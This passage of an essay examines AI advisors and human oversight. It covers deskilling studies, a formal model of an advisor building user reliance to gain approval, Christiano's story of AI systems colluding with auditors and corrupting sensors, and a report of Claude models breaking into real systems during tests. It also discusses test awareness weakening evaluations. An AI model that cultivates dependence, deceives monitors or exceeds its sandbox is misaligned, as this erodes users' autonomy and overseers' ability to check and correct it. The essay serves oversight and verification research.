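The harm depends on how people use the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted those with the assistant into six patterns:

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
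| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment. People who said they had asked GPT-5 mainly for hints or clarification later solved 76% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked mainly for answers solved 65%.

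These comparisons are not randomised. People chose how to use the AI, and more curious or able people may have chosen to ask questions. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers chose which students got a tutor that gave hints. Those students did not fall behind, so an advisor can probably be designed to preserve learning. But 61% of the people with GPT-5 in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly to get answers, and an advisor that withheld answers might lose such users to one that didn't.

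Another reply is that people can move on to higher-level skills. Accountants stopped adding columns by hand and learned to look for better tax strategies, and few people regret it. A welfare lawyer may not need to calculate a benefit herself if she can recognise a suspicious pattern of refusals. This is right about many skills, but higher-level skills sometimes develop from lower-level ones. Liu and colleagues note that people who never master fractions struggle with algebra. Bainbridge similarly argues that plant operators learn to deal with strange faults by controlling the plant on ordinary days. A lawyer who has read several hundred refused claims may notice that a date looks odd, and it is hard to know which parts of that work she could have skipped and still noticed it.

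Checking often doesn't take the same skill as doing, though the argument also assumes that it does. If an advisor says that the office refused a claim on its 61st day and cites the record, a claimant needs only a calendar to check the date. But he can't tell from a calendar whether the advisor left out a more important reason. Reliance therefore does the most damage where checking means noticing an omission or weighing one cause against another. AI advisors could reduce that damage by putting as much of their advice as possible into claims that a non-expert can check.

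For the rest, a small trained group may be enough. Four specialists could explain the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture to everyone else, and a country might need only a few hundred people who can analyse a benefits system in detail. These experts would have to keep practising, though, and someone would have to train their replacements, who will have grown up with AI advisors.

### Paying for practice

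Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that idea was "laughable", having them practise on a simulator. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. But to whoever pays, spending on human skill looks hardest to justify when the AI hardly ever fails.

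Practising without AI can also harm other people. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals found that AI raised detection rates whatever the doctor's skill. If that is right, a doctor who turns the AI off to stay in practice will miss growths that it would have caught. One way to avoid this is for the doctor to look first and then see what the AI would have marked. A caseworker could likewise decide a claim, then compare her decision with the AI's before either goes out. Patients and claimants would still benefit from the AI, and the doctor and caseworker would get feedback on their mistakes.

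Deciding claims this way for half a day each fortnight would take up 5% of caseworkers' working hours. An office under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to cancel the practice, and it might be years before anyone noticed the effect. Private firms have a further reason not to pay for it, since rivals can hire the people they have trained.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through regulation. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but American rules require airlines to train pilots to fly by hand in situations such as slow flight and unreliable speed readings. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Because the training rules bind every airline, none can undercut its rivals by skipping the practice. Passengers pay for it through their fares, and they benefit because their safety depends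 on the pilot's skill. Investigators also examine crashes in detail, so they are likely to notice if pilots lose skill.

A benefits office has no crashes to expose its mistakes, and a government that funded expert critics would be paying people to find its own errors, so it would be safer to give the money to a tribunal, an independent auditor or a legal aid fund. A simulator would at least be cheap, since it could be built from old cases and software with planted faults, such as a hidden 60-day rule. Bainbridge cautions that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so trainees would need to practise general methods of investigation as well as recognising known problems. The auditor could test candidates without AI help to decide who was qualified to check the office's system.

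Experts practising without AI would probably have to be supervised, as pilots are in a simulator, because they would be tempted to use their excellent AI advisors. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

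## Advice that increases reliance on the advisor

An AI advisor can reduce a person's control over her work even if she is always free to ignore it. After a year of good answers, a welfare lawyer might stop considering in each case whether to follow the advice. She could lose control in this way even if she were as skilled as ever and the advice were excellent. The advisor might also gain from causing this reliance, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, works out when it would.

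### When building reliance pays

The model follows one person and one advisor through a series of rounds. In each round, *t*, the advisor sends a message, *m*, and the person acts. A share ε of her behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what she would have done without it:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ)T₀(xₜ) + εₜD(xₜ, mₜ)

Here *x* is the state of her affairs, such as her caseload. T₀ gives the likely results if she acts on her own, and D gives the likely results if she follows the advice in the message. If ε is 0.2, she has a 20% chance of following the advice in that round.

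The older idea that an AI is safe if it can only talk treats ε as fixed. In this model, the advisor's own messages move it:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds it up. A flattering message would have a high η. The effect shrinks as ε grows, because she has less independent behaviour left to lose.

In each round, the advisor sends one of two kinds of message and receives approval for it. One kind gives the most helpful answer and builds no reliance. The other builds reliance but is slightly less useful, which reduces approval by *c*. With either message, the advisor also receives αε in approval, because someone who already defers to it questions its answers less and rates them higher. Building reliance therefore reduces approval in the current round but increases it in every later round.

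Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, γ, which is the weight the advisor gives to approval one round later compared with approval now. It pays only if γ is above this threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Even then, it stops paying once ε reaches a second threshold:

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ)

The second formula is exact if reliance never fades. If it does fade, the advisor stops sooner.

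In Oberman's example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance never fades. The first reliance-building message lowers the advisor's payoff by 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the payoff in every later round. Those later gains are worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), or 0.19, so the advisor gains more than it loses by sending the message. If γ were about 0.909, the later gains would be worth 0.1 and the advisor would break even.

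Each further message adds less, with a gain of 0.19 × (1 − ε). Once ε reaches about 0.47, after 64 messages, the gain is too small to justify another message. From then on the advisor only answers questions, but the lawyer now does what it recommends almost half the time. By the same formula, an advisor with a γ of 0.99 would continue until she followed about 90% of its advice.

Now suppose the relationship consists of separate sessions, and her reliance returns to zero after each one. The formulas give these results for sessions of different lengths:

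| Length of session | Later gain from the first reliance-building message (cost 0.1) | Reliance-building messages sent | Share of behaviour that follows the advice at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is small, since the advisor builds reliance only once and gains 1% of her behaviour. It matters more that the advisor has the same goal in every row. A company that tested it only in short sessions would see no sign of what it would do over a long relationship.

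Real chatbots don't calculate like this. Training a chatbot only on ratings of single answers gives it no incentive to give up approval now for more later, although training it on whether people renew their subscriptions might. The result also depends on how quickly reliance fades. If the lawyer's reliance faded by 5% a round, γ* would rise to about 0.952, and the advisor in the example would never build reliance.

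### What a cap or a reset can do

Oberman measures a person's power by what that person can secure no matter what messages the advisor sends. Suppose the lawyer wants to read every file herself, but the advisor keeps advising her to read its summaries instead. If she follows a share ε of its advice, she can count on reading only a share 1 − ε of the files.

Checking whether each message shifts the user's behaviour by more than ε doesn't protect her, because every message stays within that limit while the limit itself keeps growing. Measuring her reliance once, before she starts using the advisor, also fails because it misses this growth.

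A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. A law centre could impose one by having its lawyers handle a fifth of their cases without the advisor, so that they always read at least that fifth of the files. But the advisor would still gain by building reliance up to the cap. A cap also can't undo harm that has already happened. Suppose that every month an advisor urges the minister to permanently give up her office's right to inspect its software. Even if a cap makes her ignore 95% of its advice, the chance that she gives up the right within four years is over 90%.

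A reset returns the person's reliance to a low level after each session. If sessions are short enough, such as the 15 rounds in the example, the advisor has no reason to build reliance. But a reset doesn't limit an advisor's influence over someone who already trusts it on arrival, and can't restore the rights the minister signed away.

It would also be hard to carry out. Deleting a chatbot's memory of the lawyer would leave her habit of trusting the chatbot intact. The company could instead score the chatbot on each short session separately, so that it gained nothing from reliance that lasted into the next. In the model, that would remove the incentive, though the lawyer would keep any reliance she already had.

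Both safeguards make advisors less useful. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a chatbot that forgets a claimant's case has to ask him about it again.

The model also covers a perfectly kind advisor, which always recommends what the lawyer would have done without it. She reads every file and loses nothing in practice, but what she can secure for herself still falls as ε rises. According to the paper's supplement, "kindness does not restore the guarantee," because she could not resist if the advisor stopped being kind. That could happen overnight if the supplier replaced the AI model. Someone who gets good results only while her advisor is kind has less influence over those results, though people who care only about results may not mind, since the same is true of relying on a trusted doctor.

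### People who use advice to make their own plans

In this model, a person either follows the advisor's advice or does what she would have done without it. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out responses in between, such as when a driver infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses another route.

According to the remedy claim, advisors will produce that response. Suppose an advisor shows the lawyer that refusals jump at day 60. She might then look through her old files for similar cases, press the office to decide claims that are 58 days old, and take the pattern to a journalist. If the advisor recommended none of this, her ε could be zero even though the advisor had transformed her work. The model therefore shows that complying with an advisor's recommendations can reduce people's influence, but not whether depending on an advisor for understanding also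 does.

According to the paper's supplement, someone like her, who can use messages in making her own plans, can secure at least as much as someone who can't. The main results may therefore overstate her loss. Her advantage disappears when ε reaches 1, because she then never carries out a plan of her own. So understanding an AI-run system protects her influence only if she still acts on that understanding.

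Using advice like this gives the advisor another way to influence decisions. If it had made up the 60-day rule, the lawyer's plan would have failed even though she followed none of the advisor's recommendations.

The model also leaves out the loss of unaided skill. In the model, how well the lawyer would do alone is a fixed baseline, but people get worse at things they stop doing. Neither safeguard prevents this loss, since a reset can restore her independence without restoring her ability. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers and researchers who went without language models, every participant said that using them had held back their skills. Participants also felt pressure at work to use them. Such pressure could increase a lawyer's reliance even if her advisor never tried to.

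### Reliance in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looked for signs of excessive reliance in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The study calls this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

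Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. People seemed unable to cope without the AI in about 1 in 2,500. Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 3% of those about law and government and under 1% of those about software.

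Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have had fewer basic errors to complain about as models improved, which would make these conversations a larger part of the sample.

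Researchers need to follow the same person across conversations to see whether that person comes to rely on AI more. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysing the ChatGPT or Claude histories of 52 Americans with their permission. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The researchers counted a message as "oracle" use if it asked the AI for a verdict, interpretation, decision or ready-made message on a personal matter. For example, asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair counts, but asking what might make such criticism fair or unfair does not.

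Among a person's messages about personal matters, the odds that a message was oracle use rose by about 40% a year. The number of oracle requests more than doubled each year, but people's total messages doubled too, so oracle use stayed at about the same share of all their messages. Its share also did not change significantly in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The 52 donors were frequent users who were willing to share their histories, so other people's use may have changed less.

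Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the kind of request they made most often, and they tended to underestimate their oracle use. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to reduce it. One described asking AI to make decisions during stressful periods and making them alone again once life returned to normal. That fits the fading in Oberman's model, but reliance may not fade for a claimant who has just lost his income, because he is still in a stressful period.

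These studies also provide some evidence on one of the model's assumptions, that an advisor's messages make reliance grow. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4%, 5.5% and 4.4% of their messages, respectively. So a chatbot's behaviour seems to affect how people use it, but affirming them had no more effect than challenging them. The trend over time was also much the same in all three groups. A chatbot that steadily built reliance should have produced a steeper rise, though three weeks may be too short to see one.

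The model's assumption that building reliance lowers approval may be too optimistic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models to leave more of the thinking to the user, people preferred the original, more directive answers 54% of the time. If building reliance does not lower approval, γ* falls to zero, so even an advisor that gives no weight to the future would build reliance, and short sessions would not help. Training on approval would then be enough to produce reliance, without any planning by the AI.

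In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users mostly sought this kind of help themselves, asking what to do or what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Users gave lower ratings when they showed signs of having acted on such advice and regretted it, but those who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations highly.

### Trust lock-in

When many people rely on the same advisor, their trust can help keep it in place. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* described this risk of trust lock-in in April 2026. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. This is usually fine because it helps good tools spread, but it becomes a problem if a tool wins early trust it doesn't deserve and better ones can't displace it.

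Someone with an agenda could build such a tool deliberately. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will become popular before better ones exist, then praise itself and disparage its rivals because that is good for business. Suppose most claimants use a chatbot whose advice leaves out the 60-day rule, and a charity releases one that includes it. Many claimants will ask their usual chatbot whether the new one is any good, and even those who lost appeals because of the old chatbot's advice won't know to doubt its answer.

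Forethought presents this as a risk and gives no case where it has happened. Anyone can now ask another chatbot the same question within a minute. Lock-in would become more likely if the benefits office built one chatbot into its website, or if claimants had to leave years of records behind when they switched chatbots.

Holding back new tools would not prevent lock-in, because some tool will always be first. Forethought warns that people who worry about lock-in could make things worse by letting others be first. It recommends making tools open to audit, so that people who disagree about which one to trust can inspect the evidence. It would also like organisations whose interests match the public's to build tools. Those that can't afford to build them could publish evaluations of other people's, which would cost less and give larger companies a reason to improve.

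### Relying more on a reliable advisor

It is rational to rely more on an advisor that keeps being right. If a lawyer finds that her advisor judges 95 of every 100 refusals correctly and she judges 85 correctly, she would probably serve her clients worse by insisting on her own view. Oberman's model can't represent her reason for trusting the advisor, because the quality of the advice never affects ε. This is deliberate, because the model's guarantee is meant to hold however bad the advice is. As a result, the model doesn't distinguish trust earned through good advice from trust won by flattery.

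Some evidence suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. But it also cites one in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments. Those who started far from the AI's recommendation generally ended almost as far from it. They weren't simply complying, though ignoring advice isn't always wise.

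*Who's in Charge?* also denies that deference or lost skill is disempowering in itself. For example, it doesn't count people as having lost power if they can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. Oberman makes the opposite point with almost the same example, a driver who follows turn-by-turn directions for a year and can no longer reconstruct the route alone.

Both can be right, depending on what people need the skill for. Most drivers only need to reach their destination, but if a navigation company started sending traffic past shops that paid it, someone would have to know the roads well enough to notice. Similarly, a few people need to be able to spot a false account of the benefits office.

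For them, increasing reliance is rational only while they keep getting evidence that the advisor is reliable. A driver gets this evidence every day, because she finds out whether she arrived. The lawyer got hers by checking the advisor's answers against the files, and she checks fewer files as she relies on it more. So her evidence is likely to be oldest when she relies on the advisor most, and the supplier may have replaced the model since she collected it. Even if each increase in her reliance is sensible, she could end up unable to notice if the advisor got worse.

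Deciding some cases before seeing the advisor's answer would maintain a user's skills and keep her evidence of the advisor's accuracy up to date. If she handles 1,000 cases a year and does this for a random one in 20, she will check 50. If the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, she should find two or three mistakes. If its error rate rose to 25%, she should find about 12.

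## Checks that do not rest on another AI's word

A welfare lawyer who decides one case in 20 before seeing her advisor's answer has her own evidence of how good the advisor is. The minister has no such cases, so if an advisor tells her that the benefits office obeys the law, she can only ask a second AI whether the first is right. She then needs a reason to believe the second, and a third AI vouching for it would raise the same problem. People faced this regress long before AI, when they asked who audits the auditors. In Hardwig's chains of trust, it ends with someone who has the evidence.

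A second AI's approval of an explanation is still evidence if somebody knows how often it approves true explanations and how often it approves false ones. But those rates have to be measured on cases where a person found out the truth some other way. If another AI graded the answers, the rates are only as reliable as its grades. A rival advisor may point out what the first one left out, but somebody still has to judge between them. If the judge is also an AI, its judgment needs checking too, and so on until a person can compare an AI's account with something other than another AI's account.

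### A world with nothing left to compare

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano, who helped propose debates between AI models, imagined a society that gradually loses every check that does not rest on an AI's word. AI runs its factories, investments and defence. People can no longer judge a factory's design, so they judge AI by results: investors get paid, products sell, and cities stay safe in war games.

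Early on, an AI financial advisor puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city say that all is well. People respond sensibly to these failures by penalising AI systems for any fraud discovered later, adding cameras and other sensors, and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to make sure that nothing looks wrong, either now or next year.

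Meanwhile the automated economy gets harder to follow. Chief executives sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points. Everyone else has excellent AI tutors, and people are better educated, healthier and happier than before. But they learn far more slowly than the world changes, though nothing in the story suggests that the tutors teach badly.

For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and people slowly lose the ability to tell real ones from bogus ones. When people investigate a warning, ordinary AI auditors tell them that nothing is wrong. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. An auditor that raises the alarm about safe and dangerous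 factories alike gives people no information, however well it explains itself. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, and every report is good even though people are dead or powerless.

Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to handle AI less competently, and the outcome to be better. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that a real society might fall into open fraud and chaos much earlier. He also thought the story moved a bit fast, going from a slightly strange world to a transformed one in about three years, and that a much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. Still, he saw a reasonable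 chance that alignment isn't very tractable and that things could go this way.

The story depends on people being unable to test the sceptical auditors. At the moment, they could give an auditor 50 factories with planted faults and 50 without, and reject it if it flagged all 100. This test works as long as people can plant faults that resemble the ones they fear. They clearly can for a benefits office, since a 60-day rule is easy to add to a copy of the software.

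### What people can check for themselves

Machine-checked proof is the strongest check where it applies. Mathematicians could believe the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem without trusting the AI that proved it, because the core of Lean, the program that checks the proof, is small enough for specialists to read. A government could similarly demand a proof that changing only a claim's age never changes the office's decision. The supplier's AI could write the proof, and nobody would have to trust that AI.

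A person still has to read what was proved. Suppose the software refuses every claim that has generated three reminder letters, and the third letter goes out on about day 60. The software would in effect refuse claims at about 60 days old, but it would still satisfy a theorem that rules out refusals based on a claim's age, because it counts letters instead of days. Somebody also has to confirm that the office runs the version covered by the proof. And nobody knows how to write "treats claimants fairly" in a form that Lean can check.

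Track records cover more of what an advisor says. A national statistics agency could have an advisor forecast how many claims will be refused next month, then compare the forecast with what happened. The agency would need very little AI for this, provided it learned the outcomes from outside the system, for example by asking a sample of claimants whether they had been paid. The Ponzi scheme in Christiano's example came to light in much this way, when the client tried to withdraw his money. But developers also train AI on outcomes. A system that has learned to avoid every failure people notice will have an excellent record, but that record is weak evidence about failures they don't notice.

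Physical inspection can confirm what goes into a system and what comes out, but seldom why. An inspector in the benefits office's server room would see computers, but not the reasons for the office's decisions. She would learn more by visiting a claimant and confirming that he exists, that he is disabled and that his medical report is two months old. Christiano's inspectors fail partly because the factories they inspect mostly make parts for other factories. A benefits office is easier to inspect because an inspector can check whether a claimant received the money.

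Random audits by people take little work when faults are common. If the 60-day rule causes one refusal in ten, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen files has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one such refusal and will see five on average. At two hours a file, that takes her two and a half weeks. She needs enough practice to notice that a man with a good medical report was refused for lacking one, which is a reason for a law centre to cap its staff's reliance on AI. She should also draw the files from a list that the office's software didn't compile.

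But if a fault affects one refusal in 10,000, she has only a 0.5% chance of seeing it in 50 files. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 30,000 files, which would take more than 30 years.

AI can search for rare faults, but it is hard to check whether it missed any. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case. During security tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and in July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material for outside evaluators, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude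 reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People would have needed more than 400 working years to review the transcripts Claude searched, at five minutes each. Anyone with access can read the transcripts of the four known incidents and check what happened, but the finding that there are no others rests on Claude's word. Claude's search recovered those four, which was a useful but small test. Anthropic could learn more by hiding a hundred invented incidents among the transcripts, counting how many Claude finds, and having people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

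The same difference applies to a benefits office. An auditor can check an AI's report that refusals jump at day 60 by looking at the dates, but she has nothing in particular to look at if the AI reports that it found nothing wrong.

### What outside reviewers established about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by acting on goals that people did not intend. Claude reviews the assessment in one section of the report, but people at METR also reviewed it.

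Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable of catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

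Three people with one document could therefore judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion and identify which part of the argument mattered most. This is valuable, particularly because limited capability will stop being a reason as models improve. But they could not check whether the evidence was accurate or complete.

The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. Readers can't see those examples, so they know even less than the reviewers and have to trust the reviewers' description. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

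METR had much more access for its next assessment. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR could publish these conclusions freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to list what it couldn't discuss. The added access let METR rely less on Anthropic's word, but readers had to take more on METR's word because they couldn't see the redacted evidence.

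Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Despite these ties, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

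Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, considers AI companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the evidence themselves and find out which evaluators were good. Access to this kind of evidence let Griffin and Tang show that a rating agency had overruled its own model. Publishing evidence doesn't remove the reliance on AI, though. Cotra mentions that METR published the methods of one investigation but not its prompts, which suggests that AI did some of the investigating.

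### Loyalty, funding and public tests

A legal duty of loyalty would require the company behind an AI advisor to put the user's interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. It could close the gap that ordinary liability leaves for omissions. Under a strict duty, a man whose advisor never mentioned the 60-day rule might only have to show that the company had an undisclosed interest in keeping him ignorant, such as a contract with the benefits office. Courts and regulators would enforce the duty, and although they would probably use AI to search the company's files, a judge could read the contract herself without relying on the AI's account of it.

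The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty in 2016 for online companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' whenever the business makes money at users' expense. The objection is strongest for an advisor that depends on advertising and weaker for one that its users pay for. Loyalty also doesn't make an advisor right, and a loyal advisor that has read only the refusal letters will still give the wrong reason for the refusals.

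User-side funding removes some conflicts of interest but has the same limit. A trade union that pays for an advisor will almost certainly buy a model from one of the few large developers, and that model will make some of the same mistakes as other models. With members' permission, a union caseworker could check the service by comparing 50 randomly chosen conversations a month with the members' files. Without a check like this, the union will have to judge the advisor by whether members like it.

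A public body could also test every advisor on old cases with known answers and publish the results. It would need AI to grade most of the answers to cover hundreds of advisors each month. Grades depend on the grader, as they did in Young's study of hints, so people would have to grade a sample. An advisor might also behave better when it recognises a test. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests. Evaluators could reduce this problem by mixing in real questions that claimants had agreed to share.

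### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act counts software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so a European benefits office would have to provide these explanations when asked about such a decision.

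The original timetable brought Article 86 into effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under the proposal, a claimant could demand an explanation more than a year before the office had to keep the logs that would help check it.

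The office writes the explanation, quite possibly with AI, and Article 86 doesn't require anybody to verify it. A letter that falsely gave missing evidence as the reason could still look compliant. An older right in EU data protection law may be more useful. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit score. It held that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which examines them and decides what the person may see.

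Written explanations are also useful in bulk. Staff at a welfare charity could collect 200 of them, read them alongside the claimants' files, and find that dozens of people with recent medical reports had received the same false reason.

### Google's proposals for trustworthy advisors

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combination of technical and public checks for AI that gathers and produces knowledge with little human involvement. The researchers work at Google, which makes AI models. They acknowledge that people could come to depend completely on such AI in fields they can no longer follow.

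| Proposal | Who would run it | What would depend on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An audit trail of the evidence behind each claim | The advisor's developer | The advisor writes the trail, but people can follow it to the records |
| Signed credentials showing an AI's owner and version | Developers and whoever issues the credentials | Nothing, since checking a signature is a calculation |
| Permanent logs of what AI systems tell each other | The companies running the systems | Searching the logs, because there would be too many to read |
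| A "verifier" AI to settle disputes between two others | Not specified | The whole judgement |
| "Knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections that people have vetted | Libraries, universities and cultural organisations | Nothing, if people continue to do the vetting |
| Limits on acceptable error in fields such as medicine and law | The public, with experts and community representatives | Probably much of the testing |

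The verifier AI is the clearest case of the regress, because it also has to be checked. Marchal and colleagues would log its reasoning so that others could audit it, but someone would still have to do the audit. Signed credentials completely solve a smaller problem. They would show a lawyer that the supplier had replaced the model since she last tested it, but not whether the new model was any good.

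The most promising part of the audit trail requires the advisor to state what would prove it wrong. If it says a claim failed because of the 60-day rule, it should predict that an otherwise identical claim will succeed on day 59 and fail on day 61. A tribunal can order the office to run both claims, without assessing the advisor's reasoning. Marchal and colleagues concede that models' accounts of their own reasoning are currently often unfaithful, and warn that people may ignore a detailed explanation or trust an advisor more just because it gave one.

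One proposal for AI that outperforms people is to judge the quality of its reasoning, including its plausibility and consistency, instead of the accuracy of its answers. Relying on plausibility and consistency seems risky because a model can fluently describe a rule that doesn't exist. Testability, another of the proposed criteria, is a much better standard because it gives people a claim they can test themselves.

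They also want governments and companies to support librarians, journalists, academics and others who produce and check knowledge. For benefits decisions, a university could, with the claimants' consent, keep a knowledge sanctuary of several hundred old files in which people had established the real reason for each decision. Every new advisor could be tested on these files. The university would have to keep them secret from developers and pay people to add new ones whenever the benefits office changed its software.
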